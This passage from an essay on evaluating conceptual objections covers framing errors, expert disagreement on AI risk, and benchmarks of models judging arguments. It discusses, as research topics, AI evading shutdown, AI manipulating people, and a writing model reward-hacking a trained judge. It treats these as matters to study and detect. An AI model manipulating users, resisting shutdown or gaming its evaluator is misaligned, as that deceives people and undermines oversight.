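In the 1840s, astronomers knew that Uranus was not quite where Newton's laws predicted. The prediction relied on the laws and on the list of known planets, so either could be wrong. Urbain Le Verrier assumed the laws were right and calculated where an undiscovered planet would have to be, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune very close to that spot. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from the prediction, and Le Verrier again proposed an undiscovered planet, but this time there wasn't one. The error was in Newton's theory of gravity, and Einstein's theory of 1915 explained the orbit.

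Evidence about P1 works the same way. Suppose a test shows that foreign models are nine months behind. That conclusion assumes the test measures the abilities that matter, developers did not train their models on the answers, and they have released their best models. Someone who thinks the real gap is two years can accept the test scores and reject one of these assumptions.

Holism creates a more serious difficulty when different people check different premises. Suppose the person checking P1 expects foreign developers to keep up their pace because the leading labs' methods leak quickly. The person checking P3 thinks the research gained during a pause would do little good because foreign developers would never see it. Each verdict is reasonable alone, but they fit together only if methods for making models more capable leak and methods for making them safe do not. That might be true, since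 developers may be keener to copy methods that improve capability, but neither checker has considered it. To notice the problem, they would have to write down what each verdict assumes and compare notes. Rereading the objection would not help, because these assumptions are in the checkers' reasoning and not in the text.

Background assumptions about facts often have tests of their own. Astronomers could look for Neptune, and a checker can try a second test of foreign models that doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. Assumptions about values usually have no separate test, which makes it harder to decide which is wrong when a principle conflicts with an intuition.

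### Disputes about words

Some disagreements that seem to be about judgment are only about language. Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, discusses an example from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves so that the trunk is always between them. Does the man go around the squirrel? He passes to the north, east, south and west of it, but he never gets behind its back. People who agree about all the movements can disagree only about the meaning of "go around".

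Chalmers calls a dispute verbal if it arises entirely because people disagree about what a word means. To check, the two sides can stop using the word and look for a part of their original dispute that they still disagree about. If they find one, the dispute was at least partly about something real; otherwise, it was probably verbal.

Two philosophers might disagree about whether people could have free will if earlier events determined everything they do. They might then restate their views without the term "free will" and agree that people would often do what they want, and that nobody could have acted differently given exactly the same past. If they still disagree about whether anyone would deserve blame, their dispute was at least partly about blame.

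The method helps with P2. In the earlier example, two checkers agreed that domestic labs are more open to outside testers and that foreign developers wait longer before each release, but disagreed about who is less careful. Under the method, they have to avoid "careful" and similar words and instead say how much more likely a catastrophe would be if developers with the foreign practices took the lead.

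If they give the same answer, their dispute was verbal, at least for the purposes of this objection. They can replace P2 with a description of the practices and ask whether P3 holds for developers who follow them. If they give different answers because one thinks outside testers catch more dangerous faults than months of waiting do, they disagree about a fact, and they can check which practice caught more faults in the past. If they agree about the risk but one thinks secrecy is wrong in itself, they disagree about values, but that doesn't affect an objection whose conclusion is about risk. They may therefore not need to decide how much weight each practice deserves.

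Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, notes that if a philosophical dispute is merely verbal, we should declare it over. This can tempt anyone who wants to save time to call a dispute verbal. Chalmers is enthusiastic about checking whether disputes are verbal, but in *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress* he says he thinks more philosophical disputes are substantive than Rudolf Carnap did.

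The method also has a limit that matters for conceptual questions. If two people disagree about what a country ought to do, they can ban "ought" and restate the disagreement using "right" or "has most reason to". If they ban all such words, they may be unable to state the disagreement even though it remains. Chalmers thinks some concepts are too basic to explain in other terms. A checker should not conclude that a dispute was verbal when the parties run out of words in this way.

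Words can matter even when a dispute is verbal. Chalmers's examples include "torture" and "terrorism". Whether a community applies these words to an act can greatly affect people's attitudes to the act. "Careless" is a milder case. Two experts can agree to avoid the word, but readers of the original objection will still see it.

### How a sound objection can mislead

The AI's objection compares a pause by one country with no pause. In the earlier example where being overtaken adds 3 percentage points of risk and the safety research removes only 1, such a pause raises the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 12%. P1, P2, P3 and the conclusion are all true, so the objection is sound.

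But if foreign governments would accept a treaty under which everyone pauses, nobody overtakes, the research still removes 1 point, and the risk falls to 9%. A minister who gives up on pausing after reading the objection has missed the best of the three options, even though nothing the minister learned was false. The AI isn't entirely to blame, since the position it objected to was about one country. Its claim that "nobody else will pause if we do" may even be true, because a government that wouldn't follow another country's example might still sign a treaty. The objection misleads only if readers apply it to a different decision from the one it addresses.

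A checker can also use the wrong baseline for P3. The premise should compare pausing with not pausing, rather than a world where foreign developers lead with one where they don't. Suppose foreign developers have an 80% chance of overtaking if the country pauses and a 60% chance if it doesn't. The pause raises the chance of overtaking by 20 percentage points, and multiplying that by the 3 points of added risk gives 0.6. The research removes 1 point, so the pause lowers the risk by 0.4 points overall. A checker who multiplies the full 80% by 3 gets 2.4, subtracts 1, and wrongly concludes that the pause raises the risk by 1.4 points.

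The objection also covers only one outcome, the risk of catastrophe. A broader assessment might include deaths from delayed medicines, or the chance that one government uses AI to dominate the others. A pause could also raise the risk over the next ten years but lower it over the century, so two people judging different periods could make opposite claims about it and both be right.

Omissions are harder to find because there is no sentence to check. The original objection left out the benefits of safety research. It also left out one consideration in favor of the pause, that governments would have time to write rules, and one against it, that researchers might move to secret projects. An AI could write a long objection that is entirely accurate but mentions only the considerations on one side.

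Some of these faults can become ordinary questions for a checker:

| Framing choice | A question to check | What still needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | How likely are foreign developers to overtake without a pause? Would other governments sign a treaty? | Which alternatives the decision should include |
| Outcome | Does the verdict change with a longer period or a broader list of harms? | How much each harm matters |
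| Omissions | Which missing consideration would change the verdict most, and how large is its effect? | When to stop looking for more |
| Loaded words | Do readers rate the objection differently after neutral words replace "naive" and "careless"? | Whether the original words were fair |

The test for loaded words needs two groups of readers, each rating a different version of the argument with the same facts. A difference in ratings would show that the wording affects people, but not which group judged the argument better. "Careless" might be an accurate description that the neutral version leaves out.

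Even specialists make framing mistakes. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, revised a report on its expert panel after readers found one. The question had asked panelists to predict how a panel would later judge the speed of AI progress, which is different from asking how likely each speed is. Readers could find the mistake by reading the question carefully, without resolving any philosophical dispute.

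### A study of people who disagreed about AI risk

In April and May 2023, the same institute brought together 11 people who were concerned that AI might cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 skeptics, to find out what drives disagreement about this risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, defines such a catastrophe as human extinction or a nearly complete and lasting collapse of civilization. The concerned participants were experts, and nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-range predictions.

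Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, debated online, and held video calls in which they summarized each other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31. They also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their minds. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas, mostly for questions that would have an answer by 2030, and made forecasts on the most promising.

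Both groups could summarize the other side's arguments well, but their estimates changed little. The skeptics' median estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the political response to AI that spring rather than to the debate.

The best crux for bringing the two sides together was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with the pair of participants for whom its value was typical, whom they call Blake and Yael.

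| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | about 30.3 |
| Risk if it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

A positive finding would widen their disagreement, because Yael would become more worried and Blake would hardly react. But both think METR probably won't find these abilities. Their combined forecasts put the chance of a positive finding at 22%, so the expected gap is about 21.7 points, 1 point less than now. The published reduction is slightly larger, at 1.22 points or 5.35% of the gap, apparently because the researchers measured it on a logarithmic scale. By either calculation, about 95% of the disagreement would remain.

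That figure is for a single question, and the answers to several together might resolve more of the disagreement. The researchers didn't ask about combinations, and they didn't find every possible crux. Still, the best question that the people in the dispute found in weeks of searching would resolve about a twentieth of it.

Another question was similar to the pause example. If countries enforced an international pause of at least six months by 2030, the median concerned participant would put the risk at 9%, compared with about 22% otherwise. The median skeptic would go from 0.10% to 0.09%. These numbers don't show how much either group thinks a pause would itself reduce the risk, because a world in which countries agree to one probably differs in other ways too.

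Part of the remaining disagreement was about what kind of argument to trust. The skeptics thought the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group thought past trends were a poor guide to something as new as advanced AI. Some skeptics argued that extinction would require many things to go wrong, while some in the concerned group argued that survival would require many things to go right. As with Carlsmith's six premises, people's conclusions depend heavily on which outcome they treat as the default. None of the questions about 2030 tested that directly.

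The framing of the question greatly affected the answers. When the researchers asked about the next thousand years and added other terrible outcomes, such as AI halving the population or making most people miserable, the median estimates were 30% for the skeptics and 40% for the concerned group. The Forecasting Research Institute explains in its summary of the study that the groups still disagreed about when the danger would come. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. That difference matters to someone deciding now about a two-year pause, so the near-agreement over a thousand years doesn't settle the decision.

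The researchers chose only 22 people, and chose them because they disagreed, so the study can't show how common such disagreements are. The forecasts about what would change people's minds were also unstable. For example, participants estimated the risk of existential catastrophe if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030. The concerned group's median estimate was 37% after about ten minutes on the question and 17% after about an hour on a later version.

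Later work has not shown which side to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* looks at 38 short-range questions from an earlier tournament with 169 participants. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, though both underestimated AI progress. On four AI benchmarks, experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. But accuracy on the short-range questions barely correlated with participants' estimates of long-term risk.

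Narrower questions may have better cruxes. METR (2025) asked experts and superforecasters what would make them expect AI to speed up AI research. Both groups would learn little from AI beating people at day-long research tasks, because many already expected that by 2027. They would learn more from results on month-long projects. But they disagreed about how much to infer if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers.

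Scientists who design joint studies with their opponents have had somewhat more success. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of them said they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said there was no change, and 41% said it was complicated. They rarely gave up their original theories, but many learned more about when each theory applies. Unlike people arguing about the year 2100, they could run an experiment to test their disagreement.

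### Whether to trust AI with the judgment

People may want to ask a sufficiently capable AI to make the many judgments that tests leave open. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that advanced AIs will have to do some philosophy anyway, because much of philosophy is extending familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases, and they will encounter many of these.

Carlsmith's main example is manipulation. A very capable AI may be able to predict exactly how a person will respond to each way of explaining something. Asking the person what counts as manipulation doesn't always avoid the problem, because different ways of asking would get opposite answers. The same problem arises when an AI explains the pause objection to a minister. It has to choose a baseline and an order of topics, and it may know which choices will persuade the minister.

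Carlsmith wants AIs to do "human-like" philosophy, meaning the kind that humans would endorse on reflection. There may be no objectively correct way to extend moral concepts to cases like medical experiments on pigs, but people may still care a lot about how AIs do it. AIs would need both the ability and the disposition to reason in this way. Carlsmith expects the ability to come with general progress and worries more about the disposition, since an AI could know how humans would reason and still do something else.

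People can recognize many philosophical mistakes without solving philosophy first. They don't need a subtle theory to see that an AI should not kill people or lie about its motives. Carlsmith suggests starting with AIs that avoid such obvious wrongs, then using them to help with harder questions. Developers could train AIs on excellent examples of human philosophy, have skilled philosophers grade the AIs' work, and study how the AIs' reasoning changes on new questions. But manipulation may be too urgent to leave for later, because the AIs that help with this research could already be capable of it.

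Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has written about AI and philosophy for many years, is more worried. Nobody can yet explain what makes philosophical reasoning correct. Mathematicians can recognize a proof of a previously unproved theorem because they agree on what a proof is. Philosophers have no comparable standard, so it is unclear what developers should train an AI to do or how they would know they had succeeded. Dai also fears partial success, because people are unlikely to rely on an AI that is obviously bad at philosophy, but many might trust one that only seems much better, and they could be hard to persuade otherwise.

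Carlsmith agrees with Dai that philosophy, and especially ethics, lacks the feedback that other fields have. They disagree mostly about how far people can get without a theory of good philosophy. Carlsmith's approach has the advantage that people can often recognize good reasoning before they can define it, just as children learn to count long before anyone explains what a number is. But children learning to count find out when they have made a mistake, and Dai's point is that philosophers often don't.

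"What humans would endorse on reflection" also raises the problems of reflective equilibrium. Different people may endorse different things, and some disagree about what good philosophy looks like. An admirer of Jacques Derrida and a philosopher who favors plain logical argument might each reject the other's model answers. Carlsmith compares this to the question of whose values an AI should follow and leaves it unresolved.

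For now, an AI that checks the pause objection could avoid some of these judgments by working out the verdict under different baselines and weightings of safety practices and letting a person choose among them, though the AI would still decide which options to show.

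## How far experts and language models agree in judging objections

People who disagree about a conclusion may still agree about how good an objection to it is. If they do, their ratings can partly replace the missing answer key, and researchers can test whether language models rate objections the same way. The most detailed attempt is Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), the collection by Cooper and colleagues that includes the arguments about Aunt Dahlia and approval voting.

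### What the raters score

LMCA has grown, so figures about it come from two versions. The paper, dated September 2025 and posted online in July 2026, covers 951 rated objections to 442 positions. The larger version that Epoch AI describes has 1,461 objections to 560 positions. Most of the evidence about agreement between raters comes from the smaller version, but the newest model scores use the larger one.

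The positions cover AI safety, decision theory, ethics, philosophy of mind and politics, and many come from books, blogs and student coursework. Language models wrote about half of the objections in the smaller version. The researchers picked some of these because their best AI judges disagreed about them, so the collection is probably harder for models than a random sample of AI objections.

Raters give each objection seven scores from 0 to 1. The table applies them to the objection to a pause, with invented scores.

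| Score | What the rater considers | The pause objection |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would lose if the attacked claims were false | 1, because the position needs a pause to lower the risk |
| Strength | How far the objection refutes those claims | 0.26 (explained below) |
| Correctness | What share of the objection is true | 0.7, using credences for claims that are hard to verify |
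| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can work out what it means | 0.8, because "overtake" is ambiguous |
| Dead weight | How much of the text adds nothing to the argument | 0.1, for "well-meaning but naive" |
| Single issue | Whether it makes one point or several independent ones | 1 |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered | About 0.25 |

Raters have to read both texts fairly literally. The pause objection gets full marks for centrality because the position explicitly concludes that the country *should* pause, and a higher risk of catastrophe would be a strong reason not to. If the position had claimed only that a pause would let safety research catch up, the same objection would get a centrality of 0, even though most people who make that claim also want a pause.

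An objection also has to identify a specific problem. It gains no strength from pointing out that most philosophers disagree, or from complaining in general terms that the position doesn't justify its claims.

Six people rated objections in the smaller version of LMCA, but one of them, Emery Cooper, rated 946 of the 951. Cooper also rated all but 16 of the 1,461 objections in the larger version. A model's score on LMCA therefore mostly measures how well it agrees with one expert. The other raters' scores help show how well a second expert would do.

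### Strength and centrality as lost credence

Centrality is the share of the position's support that would be lost if the claims an objection attacks were false. Strength is the fraction by which the objection should reduce readers' credence in those claims, assuming they found the claims convincing before. Multiplying the two gives the share of support the position loses.

In the earlier example where either X or Y would establish Z, refuting X lowers the probability of Z from 75% to 50%. This is a drop of one third, so an attack on X has a centrality of 1/3. If the attack completely refutes X, its strength is 1, and the product of centrality and strength is 1/3. If it only lowers the probability of X from 50% to 25%, its strength is 1/2 and the product is 1/6. This matches the drop in the probability of Z from 75% to 62.5%, which is a fall of one sixth.

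Now suppose the objector completely refutes X but adds a worthless attack on Y. The objection attacks everything that supports Z, so its centrality rises to 1. Its strength falls to 1/3, because it refutes only part of what it attacks. The product is still 1/3, which is correct because adding a bad argument doesn't weaken a good one.

Raters often divide the same damage differently between centrality and strength. Suppose an objector complains that approval voting fails an extremely important criterion, but the criterion is unimportant. One rater may see this as a failed attack on a central claim, while another sees it as a successful attack on a minor one. Cooper and colleagues therefore compare only the products of the two scores. For the objection about Alice's strategic vote, Emery Cooper gave a centrality of 0.50 and a strength of 0.67, while Lukas Finnveden gave 0.34 and 0.94. The products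 are 0.335 and 0.32, and both raters gave the objection 0.35 overall.

The pause objection can be scored the same way. In the earlier calculation, it lowered a supporter's credence in the second premise from 0.9 to 0.664, a loss of about 26%, so its strength is 0.26. Its centrality is 1 because the position needs that premise. But these scores assume that the reader accepts the checker's credences, and a rater might score the objection lower because its premises have so little evidence.

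### Agreement before and after discussion

To find out how much experts agree, Cooper and colleagues had four people rate the same 52 objections to 19 positions. Two others rated some of the objections. They first worked without seeing each other's scores. Then they spent seven or eight hours in two meetings, plus some time writing to each other, and revised their ratings. They were told to change a score only for reasons to do with the arguments, not just because others disagreed.

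The table compares ratings with the average of the experts' final ratings, so a difference of 0 would mean perfect agreement. The overall score gets half the weight, and the product of centrality and strength gets a fifth.

| Ratings | Average difference from the final average |
|---|---|
| Experts before discussion | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Emery Cooper, first ratings | 0.123 |
| Emery Cooper after rechecking alone | 0.077 |
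| Experts after discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| GPT-5, the best model in 2025 | 0.169 |

Before the meetings, Cooper went over most of the ratings again, with AI ratings for comparison, and ended up much closer to the group's eventual view. Cooper thought that most of the benefit came from rechecking and little from the AI. So a good part of the initial disagreement probably came from misreading or haste, and having each rater do the work twice is an easy way to get some of the improvement.

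The figures for agreement after discussion slightly overstate it, because each expert's final ratings are part of the average. The experts may also have started to read objections in similar ways over eight hours of discussion, and nobody outside the group rated the same objections afterward.

For most of the large disagreements, the raters ended up within 0.3 of each other, so one person might still give 0.4 and another 0.7. Cooper and colleagues report that they sometimes found no concrete reason for differences of this size in the middle of the scale, but near the ends, even the difference between 0.01 and 0.1 usually had an explanation. A rating of 0.05 is therefore more informative than a rating of 0.5, and scores like 0.5 and 0.6 are too close to justify ranking one objection above another.

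Three disagreements remained large. In one, the raters still found each other's interpretations implausible. Another was about how much the position already accounted for the objection. The third was about an intuition in the following argument about freedom.

### Why the raters disagreed about freedom and money

The position is that a lack of money makes people less able to use their freedom but not less free, because freedom depends on whether other people have actively interfered. The objector compares a person born without legs with one whose government removed their legs at birth. Both face the same limits all their lives, so it seems odd to call the first free to walk but not the second. The objector concludes that freedom depends on people's situation, not on how they got there.

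All four raters gave this objection a centrality of 1. For strength, three gave between 0.70 and 0.83 and Emery Cooper gave 0.30. They also split on correctness, where Cooper gave 0.34 and the others at least 0.90, because the objector claims in part that the example is counterintuitive. Someone who finds it natural to say that the government took away one person's freedom and nobody took away the other's will think this claim is false. Under the rubric, raters should consider both their own reaction and what most people would find intuitive, but they still have to guess the latter.

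Interpretation caused more problems in LMCA than intuitions did. In the same argument, the position could be a claim about what people ordinarily mean by "freedom" or a proposal about which kind of freedom politics should protect. The example about legs is strong evidence against the claim about ordinary meaning if most people share the objector's reaction. It is weaker against the proposal, since a useful definition can depart from ordinary usage. Under the rubric, raters should give extra weight to the plausible readings of the position on which the objection does worst, but they may disagree about which readings are plausible.

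A rater might also think the position already allows for the point. Its defender says explicitly that freedom depends on how a situation came about, and so presumably accepts that two people in the same situation can differ in freedom. An objector who points this out may not be telling the defender anything new. But many people accept a principle before they have thought of its strangest consequences.

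The same problem arose in another of the three large disagreements, over the position that the state should make every district match the country's ethnic proportions, by moving households if necessary. The objector replied that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Overall ratings ranged from 0.13 to 0.70. Anyone who proposes moving households must know that this overrides people's choices, but the position doesn't explain why equality should matter more. Similarly, supporters of a pause have surely thought about foreign competition, but if their proposal doesn't mention it, raters can reasonably disagree about whether the AI has raised a new problem.

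Finally, raters have to decide how much outside knowledge to use. Cooper and colleagues give the example of an argument that choosing a deaf embryo is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The objector relies on person-affecting views, on which an act is bad only if it is bad for someone. Many people find such views appealing at first, but philosophers have strong arguments against them. A rater who considers those arguments will give the objection a lower score than one who judges only the text. A rater who knows the philosophical literature on liberty may also think of replies in the freedom example that the position doesn't contain.

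More context would reduce several of these problems. If the pause proposal included a paragraph on why its author thinks foreign developers would not catch up, raters would know what the author had considered, and the AI would have to address that reasoning to get a high score. Context wouldn't help much with the example about legs, where the raters seem to understand the argument the same way but react to it differently.

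Vague objections are also hard to rate. Models sometimes write a sentence that sounds like a good point, then give an example that suggests a misunderstanding of it. Raters have to decide how much credit the first sentence deserves. The same problem arises when a checker improves an argument while reconstructing it.

### How well models match the ratings

In 2025, models were clearly worse than the experts. In the test of 52 objections, GPT-5's ratings were further from the final ratings than any expert's had been before discussion. On the wider collection, only a few leading models predicted the overall score with a smaller squared error than giving every objection the average rating of about 0.3. Having models reason at length before answering usually made little difference. Cooper and colleagues guessed that developers had trained the reasoning mostly on mathematics and code, and that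 this training didn't carry over to philosophy.

Scores have risen since then. The current LMCA score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the average of the experts' ratings, multiplied by 100. Random ratings would score about 0, and even an ideal judge would probably score only about 85 because the experts' ratings are noisy.

In August 2026, Cooper and colleagues published the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which gives LMCA 60% of the weight and splits the rest equally between a test of whether a model's beliefs are logically consistent and a set of questions about decision theory. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, compared with an estimated ceiling of about 91. Even with perfect scores on the other two tests, it would need about 56 on LMCA to reach that total. Cooper and colleagues report that the best LMCA scores are still well below 85, so the top models score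 somewhere between 56 and 85. Extrapolating the trend, they expect LMCA scores to start reaching their ceiling around August 2027. Stronger models have come out since August, so the gap may already be smaller.

A model's ratings can correlate highly with experts' ratings and still be wrong in absolute terms. Suppose experts give three objections 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and a model gives them 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The correlation is perfect, but the model has rated three mediocre or bad objections as excellent. This is acceptable if the user only wants to know which objection to read first, but someone deciding whether any of them is good enough to change a policy needs the ratings themselves to be accurate.

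Models can also get a good score for the wrong reasons. In LMCA, the model-written objections are weak more often than the others, and the long ones that the researchers wrote are almost always strong. A judge that only recognized who wrote an objection would therefore do better than chance. Most of the ratings also come from one person, Emery Cooper, so a judge with better philosophical judgment than Cooper could lose points for disagreeing.

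### A judge trained on expert ratings

One way to get a better judge is to train a model on the experts' ratings, as *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes for Qwen 3.6-27B. The model rates an objection with a single digit from 0 to 9, without writing any reasoning. Its final rating is the average of all ten digits, weighted by the probability it gives each. If it gives 6 and 7 a 50% chance each, for example, its rating is 6.5. Training shifts probability toward the expert's rating and the digits next to it. This method doesn't need written explanations, which the experts had rarely provided.

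The researchers divided the objections into training and test sets in five ways, and the model improved on the unseen objections every time. It closed about half of the gap to Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model. The error measure is based on how often a judge puts two objections to the same position in the wrong order, with larger penalties when the expert rated them far apart. In one of the five divisions, the error fell from 0.111 to 0.076 after three passes through the training data, and to 0.053 after twelve, even though the longer run used fewer training examples. The model apparently had much of the ability already, and a few hundred ratings were enough to bring it out.

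Most of the improvement came from rejecting poor objections. The expert had rated every one of these 0.1 or less, but the untrained model gave the model-written ones an average of 0.72 and the human-written ones an average of 0.62. So the model somewhat favored AI writing, but its larger problem was overrating poor objections, whoever wrote them.

The model could have learned to reject poor objections just by penalizing the style of AI writing, so the researchers also tested it on reworded objections. The improvement remained, and the reworded versions got almost the same ratings as the originals. This rules out simple memorization of phrases but doesn't show that the model follows the arguments, because it could still rely on features that rewording doesn't change.

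The obvious next step is to use the trained judge to teach another model to write better objections. The researchers expect reward hacking to be a major problem, with the writing model finding ways to get high ratings without making good arguments. The judge was tested on objections from the same collection as its training objections, and nobody had written them to exploit it. A model in training would produce huge numbers of objections and learn from whichever ones the judge overrated. Even a judge that is wrong about one objection in a thousand could then end up mostly rewarding objections it had overrated. To detect this, researchers would have to keep asking experts to rate new objections during training, and stop training when the experts' ratings no longer rise with the judge's.

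### A judge that accepts too many counterexamples

The counterexample study by Drucker and Mahowald tests a narrower skill. A model proposes a counterexample to a definition, and a judge decides whether the definition really gets that case wrong. For instance, if a game is defined as "an activity done for fun", a stressed professional who isn't enjoying his poker match is a counterexample, because poker is still a game. All five human raters and the model Claude Opus 4.5 accepted this counterexample.

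As the first section mentioned, Opus accepted nearly twice as many counterexamples as the human raters did on average. Five people each rated 60 counterexamples, giving 300 judgments to compare with Opus's. In 96 cases, the person rejected a counterexample that Opus accepted, and in only 12 cases, the person accepted one that Opus rejected.

An individual rater agreed with Opus about 90% of the time when it rejected a counterexample, but only about 47% of the time when it accepted one. A model like this could save people work by throwing out bad counterexamples, but somebody would still have to check the ones it accepts. This pattern comes from a single model that is now about a year old, and the raters were the two researchers and three graduate students in philosophy, so the test is worth repeating with newer models and other raters.

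Opus's agreement with the majority of the human raters was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This was slightly higher than most of the raters' agreement with each other. The comparison favors Opus, because a majority verdict is less noisy than one person's. But the result suggests that Opus could often tell better counterexamples from worse ones and that its main fault was a low standard for accepting them. Researchers can correct a low standard more easily than an inability to tell good from bad, for example by requiring the judge to be more confident before it accepts a counterexample.

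Raters also disagreed because they interpreted definitions differently. One definition of "to accuse" was "to say someone did something wrong", and the counterexample was a mother telling her child, "You left the milk out again." Three of the five raters accepted the counterexample. Another thought that the mother was accusing the child and that the definition covered the case. The fifth pointed out that the definition could mean either saying that someone did a thing that is in fact wrong or saying that the thing was wrong.

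People or models that accept bad counterexamples may change a good definition to deal with them. Drucker and Mahowald had several models attack and repair definitions for 50 rounds. The definitions grew from an average of 11 words to 95, but their accuracy, as Opus rated it, stopped improving after the second round. By the end, Opus rated only 9% of the counterexamples as valid, even though it was a lenient judge. Someone who revised a proposal for a pause after every objection an AI raised would probably also end up with a long list of exceptions and no better proposal.

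### Choosing between safety proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can judge research plans. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for experiments on AI safety, and ten safety researchers rated them from 1 to 5. Models then predicted which of two proposals a researcher had rated higher. Like the other tests, this one had no answer key, but it is less similar to judging objections because a good proposal needs an important question and a method that will probably work.

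In a study by Baig and colleagues, four researchers rated each group of proposals, then discussed them in two separate pairs. Comparing the pairs shows whether discussion brings people closer to someone who wasn't in the conversation, which the LMCA test couldn't show. The researchers' preferences matched those of the other pair 53% of the time before discussion and 49% afterward, where 50% is chance, so discussion alone didn't bring them closer. Only the preferences that researchers felt strongly confident about after discussion did better, matching 68% of the time. Two people may therefore agree more after a discussion without having learned anything that a third person would accept. Asking how confident they are seems to help identify the judgments that others share.

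For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only preferences with strong confidence and a difference of at least two points, which left 92 pairs of proposals. They estimate that another researcher would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Almost all the other models scored close enough to 50% that their results might be due to chance, including Opus 5, which had the highest score on the Conceptual Reasoning Index that month. With so few pairs, each model's score could easily be off by 10 percentage points.

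Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although their instructions included the human raters' rubric, with its instruction not to focus on this. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. It was right on 60% of all pairs, so it was right on only about four of the 18 in which they answered the same question, much worse than guessing. It seems to consistently prefer the wrong thing, which better instructions or training might fix.

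A low score is harder to interpret. The researchers had about six minutes for each proposal before the discussion, and one commenter on *TASTE* doubted that either people or models had enough resources to give a considered opinion. A model that disagrees with hurried experts could be a worse or a better judge than they are, and running the proposed experiments could help show which. Experiments can't test most objections to conceptual arguments, so assessments of how well models judge those objections have to rely more on agreement with experts.

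### Whether taking objections apart improves the ratings

None of these tests directly compares judging a conceptual objection as a whole with judging it piece by piece. The closest comparison in the earlier sections is between whole and premise-level judgments of scientific reviews. Its results were mixed, and combining the two kinds of judgment gave the best score.

LMCA's raters score several aspects of each objection as well as the whole, but this does not answer the question, because they have to start from centrality times strength when they choose the overall score. The product and the overall score therefore agree partly by design. For the objection about legs, the products were 0.30, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.83, and the overall scores were 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. Scoring the aspects separately helped the raters see where they disagreed, but no second group rated the same objections without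 doing so.

A direct test could randomly assign experts to two groups. One group would read each objection and give it an overall score. The other would write out the objection's premises and check its logic and facts before scoring it. Researchers could compare how well the members of each group agree and how often they miss planted errors. Agreement alone wouldn't be enough, since experts who work from the same reconstruction may agree only because they inherit its mistakes. Each expert in the second group should therefore write their own. Both groups should also have the same amount of time, because any advantage might otherwise come from reading the objection twice, which already helped Emery Cooper without a reconstruction.
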